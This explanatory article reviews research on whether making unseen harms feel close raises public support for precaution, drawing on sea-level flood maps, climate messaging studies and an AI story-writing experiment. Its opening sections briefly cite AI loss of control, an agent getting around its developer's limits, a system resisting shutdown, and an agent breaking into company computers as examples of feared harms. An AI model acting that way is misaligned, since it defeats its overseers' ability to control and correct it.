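# Public support for precautionary policies against AI harms that are not yet observable

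## What it means to support precaution before harm appears

Public support for precaution is people's willingness to back rules or public spending meant to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. Some of the harms that researchers fear most from artificial intelligence (AI) have never occurred, so voters must judge them from forecasts, trends and partial warnings. People also had to take a view on rising seas, the ozone layer and mobile-phone masts before anyone could show them any damage. Studies of those cases supply much of the evidence on how the public might respond to AI.

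### Harms that nobody has seen yet

AI harms differ in how visible they already are. Deepfake fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to imitate someone's face or voice and persuades a victim to send money, is an observed harm with known victims and losses. Mass job loss is partly visible. Some employers have cut jobs and named AI as the reason, but AI has not yet put a large share of any country's workforce out of work. Loss of control, in which very capable AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them, has not caused a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is a not-yet-observable harm, meaning a predicted harm that has never occurred, though its precursors may be visible. One precursor is an AI agent that gets around its developer's limits. People can look at the same agent and disagree about whether a catastrophe will follow.

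For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Voters wanted slower AI development than the experts did, but both groups thought existential risks such as the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging. So a campaigner probably has little need to persuade anyone that such a collapse would be bad. People's doubts are about whether it will happen, which nobody can show.

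A precautionary policy is a rule or expenditure that a government adopts to prevent a harm before there is proof that it will occur. Examples for AI include a law requiring developers to submit their most capable models to outside testing before release, a treaty halting the training of models beyond a set level of capability, and public funding for research into keeping such models under human control. Compensation for victims of deepfake fraud would not qualify, because that fraud already occurs.

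The precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which held that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle settles much about AI, because most versions apply only once the scientific evidence passes some threshold, and experts disagree too strongly about AI for anyone to be sure that it has. The project also cites a more fundamental objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that blocking a technology does harm too, by withholding its benefits, and the principle gives no guidance on weighing those benefits against the risks. This objection also matters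 for interpreting opinion surveys, since a respondent can fully believe a warning about AI and still oppose a pause because she highly values the medicines that AI might help to find.

### The evidence a communicator can offer

Someone who wants precaution against an unseen harm cannot point to the harm. What remains is indirect, and each kind of evidence leaves the audience with something to take on trust:

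- A forecast gives a date, a probability or a scenario, such as the odds that researchers put on human extinction. The audience has to trust the forecaster.
- A measured trend shows change that has already taken place, such as several years of rising AI test scores. This is observed-trend framing. People can check the past, but they have to supply the step from the trend to the harm themselves.
- An explanation of the mechanism tells people who know little of a harm how it would come about and what it would do, for instance why a system trained to reach a goal might resist a shutdown. This is education about future effects. An audience can follow the reasoning perfectly and find it weak.
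- A real incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, needs no forecaster. People may still doubt that it has any bearing on something far larger.

Researchers can randomly assign people to see forecasts, trends or explanations, but not to be exposed to a real incident. Evidence about the effects of incidents therefore comes mostly from polls taken before and after them, and other news in between may also have changed people's opinions.

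### How to read a survey experiment

In a survey experiment, each respondent gets a randomly chosen message. The groups that get different messages start out alike on average, so if their later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows what to look for in a study of support for precaution. It examined cuts to US science funding, whose consequences most people cannot yet see. Some participants worked with an AI writing tool on a scenario in which cuts to training grants had left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. A control group read a story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by an immunotherapy, which earlier researchers had used to encourage support for science. This comparison guards against the possibility that participants simply gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Another control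 group used the same writing tool on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity, so the tool's novelty could not explain the result. The researchers used separate questions to measure how close the issue felt and what people thought of the policy. They also registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one afterwards.

Surveys use scales of different lengths, so researchers often state an effect in standard deviations (SD), the SD being the typical spread of answers in a group:

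effect size *d* = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD

Suppose that support for a pause in AI development averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the control group and 4.75 among people who saw a message, with an SD of 1.5. The effect is 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5 SD. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message is more supportive than about 69% of the control group, compared with 50% for the average person who didn't see it. An effect of 0.1 SD would raise that share from 50% to only 54%.

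Half an SD is a large effect for a short message, but the two groups still overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the treated person would be more supportive about 64% of the time. The average effect also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because everyone might have moved by three-quarters of a point, or a quarter of the sample by three points.

### Does a closer harm win more support?

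Much of the advice on communicating unseen risks is based on the idea of psychological distance, which is how far a harm feels from oneself. The four dimensions of this distance are time, place, social connection and likelihood. An AI catastrophe can seem remote on all four because it might happen decades from now, begin in a laboratory in another country, harm strangers first, or never happen.

According to construal level theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, people think about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

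Communicators usually take the theory to predict that closer harms win more support. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) explain that people who picture a danger only vaguely have no specific idea of what to do about it, so a nearer and more concrete picture should make them readier to act. But they also point out that abstract thought helps people plan for the long term and control themselves, which should favour precaution. The theory can therefore give a reason to expect either result.

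Calderon and colleagues tested the theory's core claim, that distance makes thought more abstract, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. To test distance in time, they asked participants to imagine everyday activities happening either tomorrow or next year, and then to choose between a description of each activity's purpose and a description of its steps. For example, growing a garden can be described as "getting fresh vegetables" or "planting seeds". Positive numbers in the table favour the theory, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values compatible with the data.

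| Distance | Original study (SD) | Replication (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social connection | no single original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | no single original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The original effect of time would put the average person in the distant condition at the 82nd percentile of the near condition, but the new estimate puts that person at the 53rd. A study would need almost 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median earlier experiment had 70. The negative result for social connection came from a fault in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering, and participants described people similar to themselves in more flattering terms. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.006 SD.

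In a separate audit with similar results, researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published construal level studies with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. They reported the findings at SIPS (2025), a conference on improving psychological science.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, objects that the multi-laboratory project included many inattentive participants and people answering in a second language, that some translations lost the meaning of the materials, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. Its reanalysis and new study both show an effect of time. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also has reservations about the design and measures, and argues against treating the result as a plain success or failure. Some of these objections have merit.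 For instance, the check on whether the distances felt different used participants from a different one of the four experiments. Inattention looks like a weaker explanation, since dropping the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question left the estimate for time at 0.08 SD, though the interval then just included zero. A modest effect of time may well be real, but an effect anywhere near the original size is now hard to believe.

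None of this directly tests whether people support precautions more when a harm seems closer. The replication measured abstract thinking, not support for policy, so it removes a reason for expecting the effect without showing that the effect is absent. Wang and colleagues studied willingness to act on climate change in two surveys of about 217 Australians each and an experiment with 319 people. In the first survey, but not the second, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment. In the experiment, changing how distant climate change seemed and how abstractly people thought did not increase behaviour such as donating. One possible explanation is that caring about a problem leads people to see it as near, rather than the other way round.

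### From closeness to action

"Support" covers several outcomes, which researchers often picture as a sequence. The first is closeness, the sense that the harm is near, and the second is worry about it. Policy support is a stated preference for a particular measure, such as compulsory testing of AI models. Salience is how high people rank the issue among the problems they want the government to deal with. Action means voting, donating, writing to a representative or attending a protest.

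Survey questions can combine these steps or separate them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and, as a separate item, how far respondents agree that "AI requires regulation". A respondent can see AI as a risk without wanting it regulated, or want regulation while seeing AI as an opportunity. The regulation item does not measure policy support in the strict sense, because it names no specific policy or trade-off. People who agree that AI needs regulation may still disagree about a treaty that limits what their own country can build.

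A message can succeed at one step without affecting the next, because each step also depends on things the message did not address. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) studied attitudes to AI rules in the European Union using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers depend on which others. Awareness of the rules was associated with interest in AI and with looking for information about it. Support for legal requirements was associated more with trust, perceived risk and whether respondents thought existing policy was adequate. A campaign could therefore teach people a lot but change few people's views if they already trust the regulator to cope. The map shows associations and cannot prove causation, but the pattern is plausible.

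Survey respondents can tick "support" for a dozen policies in a minute, but ranking issues requires them to weigh AI against rent, hospitals and crime. Acting on their support takes time or money, and it also requires an opportunity, such as a candidate who has taken up the issue.

A message's effect can shrink a lot as it passes from one attitude to the next. Suppose a message raises closeness by 0.5 SD, and each step passes on 40% of its gain to the next. Worry then rises by 0.2 SD, policy support by 0.08 and salience by about 0.03, which most surveys are too small to detect. Opinions also may not change in this order. A dramatic incident can raise AI's rank among national problems without changing views on any particular law, and some people support a law because their party does, even though they don't worry much.

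### When a finding carries over

A finding about one risk carries over to another if it has the same direction and roughly the same size for both. Methodologists treat this as a question of external validity, which requires similar results across people, messages, outcomes and settings.

The people in a study may differ from the public whose views matter. Participants in the construal level replication were under 22 years old on average, and most laboratories gave them course credit for taking part. If a sample includes some older people, researchers can give those people's answers more weight, but only if the researchers know which traits affect how responsive a person is to the message.

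Messages are harder to match. A map of a flooded street uses measured heights and the reader's own address, while a story about AI escaping human control depends on an argument that experts dispute. The story may work less well for that reason, even if both make the danger feel equally close. Outcomes are also hard to match, because an answer given minutes after reading something may predict a vote a year later poorly.

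Differences in setting are the hardest problem for studies of AI. An experiment run before any serious AI incident has no respondents who have lived through one, and reweighting the sample cannot correct for their absence. The researcher has to argue that the change in setting makes no difference, or identify what has changed and show how it alters the effect.

Predicting the direction of an effect requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. If a measured trend raised concern about some other risk, we can expect one to raise concern about AI as long as nothing in the new case reverses the effect. Predicting a rise of 0.2 SD requires a close match on people, message, outcome and setting, or a good estimate of how much each mismatch changes the effect.

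## Sea-level rise: showing people a future flood where they live

A flood map should be a nearly ideal test of whether showing people a danger close to home increases their support for policies against it. It puts a future danger on streets the viewer knows, and people can understand it without knowing any theory. In the United States, anyone can look up a coastal neighbourhood on the privately funded Surging Seas site or in a viewer built by NOAA, the government's ocean agency. When researchers tested maps like these on coastal residents, several results were the opposite of what the map-makers wanted.

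### The San Francisco Bay Area

Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel published the best-known of these experiments in 2019. The study had 2,201 respondents from Bay Area zip codes, according to *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on it. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group a map of their own zip code, marked with the land that would flood if the sea rose by one metre, and showed the rest no map. Everyone then answered questions about their concern and policies for adapting to higher seas.

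Most respondents thought that sea-level rise would not harm them personally, and that the worst of it would fall on future generations and developing countries, so the map had plenty of room to make the threat feel closer. The same problem, that many people regard rising water as a remote, slow-moving disaster, prompted a separate household survey, summarised in UC Davis' *Citizen Perceptions of Sea-Level Rise*.

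Seeing the flood maps lowered people's concern. Most of the fall came from people who already accept climate science, whom a campaigner would have expected to be the easiest to persuade. Residents of zip codes facing extreme flooding reacted less negatively, but many people in zip codes with some projected flooding still became less worried for themselves. The sample was large enough that even a small fall could be statistically clear. If about half the respondents saw a map, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations.

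After seeing the maps, people were less worried but as willing as before to spend public money on adaptation. "Backfire" is therefore too strong a word for the effect on policy support, although the maps were meant to increase that support and did not.

### Why would a flood map reassure anyone?

The 2035 Initiative suggests that a bird's-eye map draws attention to private property and away from what a flood does to roads, public services and the local economy. Someone with a vague worry about the whole region may see that her own house stays dry and worry less. If that is what happened, much of the reaction was reasonable, because a one-metre rise floods only some low-lying land, and people who had pictured something worse learned that their homes were safer than they had thought.

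A 2024 follow-up makes it harder to believe that this is the full explanation. Mildenberger and a larger team recruited more than 1,000 people, partly to find out whether the first result would hold outside the progressive Bay Area, according to Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change*. Participants lived near the projected edge of flooding in 2100, in the Bay Area, Palm Beach County in Florida, Norfolk in Virginia and Ocean County in New Jersey. Some saw an aerial map of their census tract with their address highlighted, and the others saw no map, according to PreventionWeb's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*.

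*Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of the new study, reports that concern fell again, even among people whose own properties were projected to be under water this century. Relief at finding their homes dry can't explain the drop in this group. They may have expected the water to come sooner or rise higher. Or the date may have lowered their concern, since a map of 2100 shows a flood close to home but most of a lifetime away.

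The team also told some Californians how flooded infrastructure would lengthen their commutes, and this raised concern. The contrast fits the idea that maps narrow people's attention to their own property, but doesn't prove it, because a longer commute differs from a flood map in many other ways. It affects people whose houses stay dry, and it is easy to imagine in everyday life. The researchers hypothesize that information about water supply or sewage might work similarly.

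### South Florida

Palm and Bolsen surveyed about 1,000 residents of 166 coastal zip codes in south Florida, on both sides of the peninsula, in the last three months of 2018. Quotas kept the numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents roughly equal. Half the sample saw a map from FloodIQ.com, a site run by the non-profit First Street Foundation, which had been advertising beside house listings. The map showed the viewer's own city after a direct hit from a Category 3 hurricane in 2033, if seas kept rising at their present rate. That was only 15 years away, within the life of a 30-year mortgage, so this map showed a harm that was close in time as well as place.

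Palm and Bolsen (2023), in *Perspectives of Southwest Florida Homeowners and Real Estate Agents before Hurricane Ian*, analysed the 461 respondents who owned homes in south-west Florida, 230 of whom had seen a map and 231 of whom had not. They answered five questions: whether climate change is happening, whether it makes storms more intense, whether it is linked to sea-level rise, whether their own home is susceptible to rising seas, and whether rising seas would reduce its value. Across the whole group, the map had almost no effect on any of the answers.

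Seeing the map made Republicans less inclined to say that climate change is responsible for more intense coastal storms. On a five-point scale, Republicans who hadn't seen the map averaged 2.8 and those who had averaged 2.3. The Democrats' averages were 4.3 and 4.2. Republicans who saw the map were also less inclined to believe that climate change is happening at all.

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on storms about once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01). If the 191 Republicans split about evenly between the two groups, the gap is roughly 0.4 SD, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7, which is a lot for one picture. But five questions and three party groups allow fifteen comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value of about 0.003. That correction is too harsh, because answers to the first three questions are probably correlated, but the result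 is still only suggestive.

The finding about people's own homes is more relevant to the idea of closeness. Only 38% of Republicans, 42% of Democrats and 55% of independents thought their home was susceptible to sea-level rise, and seeing the map did not change this. Palm and Bolsen conclude at the end of the article that the maps made Republicans less likely to think their own homes were at risk, but the test they report found no effect on anyone. The test is the better guide, although with about 230 people per group it would probably have missed a rise of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Some respondents also lived in outlying suburbs and could not find their house on the map.

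*Sea-level rise won't affect my house*, Palm and Bolsen's article on the full survey, reports that people who saw the maps were on average less likely to believe in climate change. The smaller group of south-western homeowners showed no average drop in belief. In both accounts, Republicans reacted most strongly.

The two researchers suggest that Republicans may have dismissed the map because it challenged their party's position, or because they already distrusted this kind of information. They also suggest that homeowners of every party had a financial reason to reject the idea that their houses would lose value. The survey didn't measure motives, so both explanations are guesses. The financial one can account for homeowners' low sense of risk before they saw the map, but the map didn't change their sense of risk, so there was no reaction to explain.

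People in the Bay Area and Florida reacted differently. In the Bay Area, people who accept climate science became less concerned about sea-level rise, while in Florida, members of the party that more often doubts climate science became more doubtful about it. A fix for one reaction, such as talking about commutes, might do nothing for the other.

House buyers in the region seemed just as unmoved by flood maps outside the experiment. Since 2020, property listings on the main US estate agents' site have included flood maps and a risk score from 1 to 10. Palm and Bolsen surveyed 198 south-western agents late that year, and only 28% said buyers avoided low-lying property at least somewhat frequently. Estate agents have an interest in playing down such caution, and the housing market was booming at the time. In September 2022 Hurricane Ian, a Category 4 storm, struck the same coast, killing nearly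 150 people and causing an estimated $67 billion in damage. Only 38% of the surveyed homeowners had held flood insurance. Within a month of the storm, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that buyers were flocking to the damaged cities.

Maps have not lowered concern everywhere. College students shown an interactive map of Sarasota, Florida, became more worried, though the increase was larger among students from far away than among those who lived nearby. In Vietnam, a map of projected flooding made people in the exposed areas more willing to move and had no clear effect on people elsewhere, which is how a map should work. One difference is that the Vietnamese question was about a personal decision that depends directly on where the water will go, whereas the Florida questions were about climate change, on which people had already taken sides.

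### What the surveys show, and what they can't

The evidence that people respond more to a threat that feels close comes largely from surveys. Reny, Reeves and Christenson (2022), in *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns*, used data from more than 519,000 survey respondents and nearly 30,000 precinct-level voting returns, and found that coastal residents affected by sea-level rise are more likely to support policies to limit climate change. *Global public concerns about climate change*, an analysis of a 2021 poll in 121 countries, found more concern among people who had been harmed by severe weather or knew someone who had. Maiella, La Malva and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, reviewed 19 studies and concluded that people who see climate change as nearer are generally readier to act on it. But they also found that some people did nothing even though they felt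 climate change was real and close, while others acted even though they saw it as remote.

None of this shows that making climate change feel closer would create support. One reason, raised earlier in connection with Wang and colleagues' surveys, is that caring about a problem may make it seem near. Another is that a third factor may drive both answers. Suppose a coastal town has 100 people who trust climate scientists and 100 who don't. Among the trusting, 80 feel that climate change is near and 80 support a tax for a sea wall. Among the distrustful, the figures are 30 and 30. Suppose also that, within each group, feeling that it is near makes no difference at all to whether someone supports the tax:

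| | Feel it is near | Of these, support the tax | Feel it is distant | Of these, support the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Don't trust them | 30 | 9 | 70 | 21 |
| Whole town | 110 | 73 (66%) | 90 | 37 (41%) |

In this invented example, a pollster would find a gap of 25 percentage points between people who feel near and people who feel distant, yet a campaign that made everyone feel near would win no extra votes. Real partisan divisions are at least as wide as those in the example. In a 2022 US survey that Palm and Bolsen cite, 97% of liberal Democrats believed that climate change was happening, compared with 46% of conservative Republicans. Statisticians can adjust for party, but they can't adjust for unmeasured influences.

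The coastal study is harder to dismiss, because people's opinions don't affect the elevation of their street. People do choose where to live, but those who fear the sea would probably avoid the shore, which would tend to hide the effect rather than create it. Still, living beside rising water for years is very different from looking at a map for five minutes. Reny and colleagues also found the strongest association among people firmly attached to their communities, not among those with the most to lose, so a message about the viewer's own property may appeal to the wrong concern.

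### Trying to change how near it feels

An experiment can get around these problems if its message changes how distant the threat feels. The first of two experiments in Zhang, Xu and McCauley (2025), *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, had trouble with this step. The researchers recruited adults in Texas and expected a message about a recent disaster there to make climate change feel closer. Other participants read about climate damage far away or were in a control group. The survey then asked how much participants agreed with statements such as "serious effects of climate change will mostly occur in areas far away from here".

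Among the 472 people in the analysis, those who read the local message felt no closer to climate change than those who read the distant one. Which message people read also made no significant difference to perceived risk, policy support or intentions to act. The familiar correlation still appeared, as people who felt closer to climate change were more engaged with it regardless of which message they had read.

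Responses also depended on people's values. People high in self-transcendence, who care more about others and nature, were more engaged in general, and their intentions to act were more closely tied to how near the threat felt. This link was weaker among people high in self-enhancement, who put more weight on their own success and comfort. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Vermont residents read about a flood in either Vermont or Pakistan. Those with strong self-enhancement values were less willing to act after reading the local story than after reading the distant one or no story at all. The researchers' explanation is that a threat close to home provokes more defensive scrutiny in people whose outlook it contradicts. Palm and Bolsen think something similar happened with Florida's Republicans.

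The Texas experiment dropped 305 of the 777 people who finished the survey (39%) for failing attention checks, one of which asked them to summarise the message they had just read. If one message was duller than the other, more of its readers may have failed that check, so the people left in the two groups may no longer have been alike.

In the second experiment, which had 414 participants, some people wrote about an experience of climate change that had made them anxious. This raised their anxiety more than a local message did. More anxious people saw more risk, supported more policy and put more effort into a task that benefited the environment. The researchers suggest that making people anxious could be the better strategy. It might be, but they randomly assigned the writing task, not the anxiety. People who are easily made anxious about the climate may already have favoured climate policy,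 so the same objection applies to the link between anxiety and support as to the link between closeness and support.

Schuldt and colleagues (2018) studied a place far from the United States, the Maldives, and used visual cues to make the islands seem nearer or farther away. According to Maiella and colleagues, the 251 American participants (average age 36) judged the distance and then rated their support for climate policies in 12 questions, each on a ten-point scale. Palm and Bolsen list the study among those that found no effect.

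These experiments are evidence against the large effects that communicators hoped for, but they were too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 472 people in three groups, the Texas study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 SD. A two-group study with 251 people would need a difference of about 0.35 SD for the same chance. Most political messages have much smaller effects.

### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

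Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. With roughly 5,000 people per intervention, the study could detect effects as small as about 0.06 SD. One intervention aimed to reduce psychological distance by giving people examples of recent climate-related disasters in their own country and asking them to write about the effects on their community.

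The team measured four outcomes separately. The last was an actual task in which participants worked through dull pages of numbers, and the project paid for trees in return. A different intervention came first on each of the outcomes that moved:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Reducing psychological distance | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child of the next generation | +2.6% |
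| Willingness to share information | Reading alarming facts | +12% |
| Tree-planting task | None | No increase |

The proximity message increased belief more than any other intervention tested, but only by 2.3%. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that such messages have any effect. The message was not the most effective at raising policy support, and no intervention persuaded people to do more of a tedious task.

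The alarming facts show most clearly why a campaign should not judge a message only by how often people share it. They were easily the best way to get people to share climate information on social media. But according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), they also reduced policy support among climate sceptics and reduced tree planting across the whole sample.

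The winning letter made the future feel closer by tying it to a person. Participants wrote to a child they knew, so they could picture someone in particular among the distant people whom climate change will harm. But participants also had to account for what they themselves were doing, and the test can't show which part worked. The letter's effect varied widely between countries. Policy support rose by 10% in the United States and Brazil, 8% in Ghana and 7% in Russia, but fell by 3% in Serbia and the United Arab Emirates and by 2% in India. Among 63 countries, a few extreme results will arise by chance, so an American campaign can't count on a 10% gain.

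Small effects are also unsurprising because most of the audience already agreed. Across the sample, 86% recognised the threat of climate change and 70% supported policies to deal with it.

### Is climate change already near?

Van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that researchers have overestimated how distant climate change feels, because most people already think it is happening now and affects the places where they live. If they are right, proximity messages try to correct a belief that few people hold. Zhang and colleagues cite figures consistent with this, including an estimate that 64% of US adults say climate change affects their local community. Yet only about a quarter of Americans see limiting their own carbon footprint as a high priority, so a belief that the harm is far away can't be the only thing holding the others back.

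Defenders of proximity messages could reply that if most Texans already feel that climate change is near, a story about a Texan disaster has little distance left to remove, and its failure doesn't show how such stories affect people who still feel far away. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, calling it a floor effect. The reply is fair for their experiment but weaker for the flood maps, because most of the Bay Area respondents did think that sea-level rise would not harm them personally, and the maps still lowered their concern.

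That Bay Area answer also shows a gap in van Valkengoed and colleagues' argument. A person can agree that climate change is affecting her state and still expect her own house to be fine, yet polls about local effects will count her as someone who sees climate change as close to her. The dispute is over whether people like her fail to support policy because they don't feel personally at risk. Settling it would take an experiment that gives such people a message, confirms that it makes them feel personally at risk, and then measures their support for policy. The flood maps were shown to such people but did not make them feel more at risk.

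The defenders' best practical result comes from an Australian experiment by Nobel and Hiscox (2025) with nearly 13,000 homeowners in areas vulnerable to wildfire, as Nautilus' *How to really convince people to prepare for climate disasters* recounts. All of them received an email with advice such as cleaning gutters and cutting back trees, and a random half got a version that mentioned their own suburb several times. Naming the suburb increased the reach of the advice. The researchers, quoted in Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen*, recommend it to public authorities as a cheap method that they could use widely, which it probably is. But clearing gutters takes a homeowner an afternoon and protects her own house. The experiment didn't test whether naming the suburb would also win votes for a sea wall or a carbon tax, which would cost her money and mostly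 protect other people.

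## Personal stories about satellite attacks and research cuts

Flood maps did not make coastal residents feel more at risk, so that research could not test how policy support changes when a harm feels closer. *The As-If Machine*, an October 2026 preprint by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reports two experiments that could test this. Americans spent six or seven minutes writing, with a language model's help, about how their own lives might look after an event they had never experienced. The event felt much closer afterwards, but support for policy rose a lot in one experiment and barely, if at all, in the other.

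### How the tool builds a story

Participants first fill out a form about themselves. For the satellite story, they report which state they live in, what they rely on most in a normal day, how much cash they would have if card readers failed, and whom they would most want to reach if the phones went down. For the story about research cuts, they describe their greatest health concern, their finances and a typical Friday afternoon.

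Four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then work from the answers. One writes a personalised opening, which appears at the top of the page. Another predicts how the event would affect the participant, and a third combines the opening and the predictions into a plot. Participants see only the opening, but the plot guides the fourth agent, which suggests a few words whenever they pause mid-sentence. They can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing. Someone who carries no cash might read that her card has failed in a shop, start a sentence about putting the groceries back, and get a suggestion about the queue at an out-of-order cash machine.

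Early testers disliked it when the tool completed "I was..." with an emotion they did not feel, so the researchers instructed it not to fill in the writer's feelings. Participants accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%.

### What the two experiments found

The science experiment, which used the story about the long wait for a specialist, ran in April 2026 with 1,007 participants. The satellite experiment followed in August with 894 participants and used a story about hackers disabling a satellite network, which knocked out navigation, card payments and phone service for days.

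The satellite study used the same two kinds of control group as the science study but replaced the story of the girl's cancer cure with a NATO workshop scenario about a satellite attack. In both studies, the unrelated writing was about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Compared with expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
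|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Policy attitudes, satellites | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The gains in closeness are large and nearly identical, though some of the gain came easily because of what the questions asked. One question asked whether participants could imagine how the event would affect them, which they had just spent several minutes doing. But these participants also rated the satellite issue as more relevant to their lives, at 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.6 among people who read the NATO scenario and 5.8 among those who wrote about something else.

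The 0.16 figure overstates the tool's effect on support for science funding because it compares the tool with the cancer story, whose readers ended up, if anything, slightly less supportive than people who had written about celebrities or colours. Compared with that unrelated writing, the tool's effect was 0.10 SD and could well be zero.

The satellite result is much stronger. On a 100-point scale for the direction of spending on satellite security, people who wrote about an attack averaged 74, and people who wrote about something else averaged 66. The overall index also included how important the issue seemed and whether participants would vote against politicians who cut the funding. All three parts rose by at least 0.4 SD against either control group, so the increase in the index includes an increase in policy support. However, these were on-screen answers that had no consequences for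 the participants.

### Why satellites and not science?

The researchers think that people had already made up their minds about science funding, but that few had a settled opinion on satellite security. Of about 8 million US news stories from the previous two years, 493 contained the phrase "science funding" and 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Among control participants, ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% in attitudes to satellite security. In comments on the exercise, 13.7% of participants in the science study referred to views they already held, compared with 6.5% in the satellite study.

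They also looked for other explanations for the gap. The interface had changed between the studies, but people doing the unrelated writing did not rate the newer version better. Adjusting for differences between the samples did not change the gap. The cancer story was more moving than the NATO scenario, but that difference accounts for at most a fifth of the gap against the expert-written stories and none of the gap against unrelated writing.

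The change in outcome measures is harder to dismiss. The science study had only two attitude questions. One asked how much participants had personally benefited from American science in the past decade. That isn't a policy question, and a story about waiting for a doctor gives people no reason to answer it differently. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Answers varied widely, with an average between 17% and 19% and an SD of more than 20 points. The researchers wrote new questions for the satellite study because they couldn't tell whether the tool had failed or they had measured the wrong thing.

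Random scatter makes an effect look smaller in SD terms, because it inflates the SD:

observed effect = true effect × √(share of the variation that reflects real opinion)

Suppose the story really raised support for NIH spending by 0.56 SD, the effect found for satellite spending when the comparison was unrelated writing. If only a quarter of the variation in the NIH answers reflected real opinion, the measured effect would have been 0.28 SD. It was 0.12, with an interval reaching up to 0.27. So noise could explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Noise would also have weakened the link between ideology and attitudes to science, yet that link was still the stronger of the two. It is therefore the best evidence that settled opinions played some part.

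### Familiarity with the issue

The researchers expected the tool to work best on people who knew little about the issue, so they first asked everyone to rate their familiarity from 1 to 7. Among people who answered 1 or 2, the story raised support for science funding by 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing. It had almost no effect on everyone else (−0.01 SD). For satellites, the effect was 0.84 SD among people with low familiarity and 0.53 SD among everyone else.

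The statistical support for this difference is patchy. In the satellite study, the preregistered tests confirmed it only in the comparison with unrelated writing, not with the NATO scenario. When the researchers treated familiarity as a continuous scale, greater familiarity clearly predicted a smaller gain in closeness compared with unrelated writing, but the pattern for policy attitudes was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

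Familiarity also can't explain why the results for the two issues differed so much. The average familiarity rating was about 2.8 out of 7 in both studies, and people familiar with satellite security changed their views more than people unfamiliar with science funding. That makes sense if people who know almost nothing about research grants can still get an opinion on them from a political party or a general trust in scientists.

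### Did closeness change people's minds?

The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which splits the story's effect into a part that passes through closeness and a part that does not. The first part is the rise in closeness multiplied by the strength of the link between closeness and attitudes. For science funding, compared with unrelated writing, that is 0.80 × 0.41, or about 0.33 SD.

This doesn't prove that closeness changed anyone's attitude. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on climate anxiety, the researchers randomly assigned a writing task, not the feeling. They also asked about closeness and attitudes in the same sitting, and some people give high numbers on every scale. The link was just as strong among participants who had written only about celebrities or colours, although their task gave them no reason to feel closer to science funding.

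The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the indirect effect. It would have to create a correlation between closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 for science funding and about 0.6 for satellites. These thresholds are less reassuring than they sound because, in a linear model like this one, each is the correlation that remains between closeness and attitudes after accounting for which task people did. The indirect effect would disappear if something else produced all of that correlation, which was the original concern.

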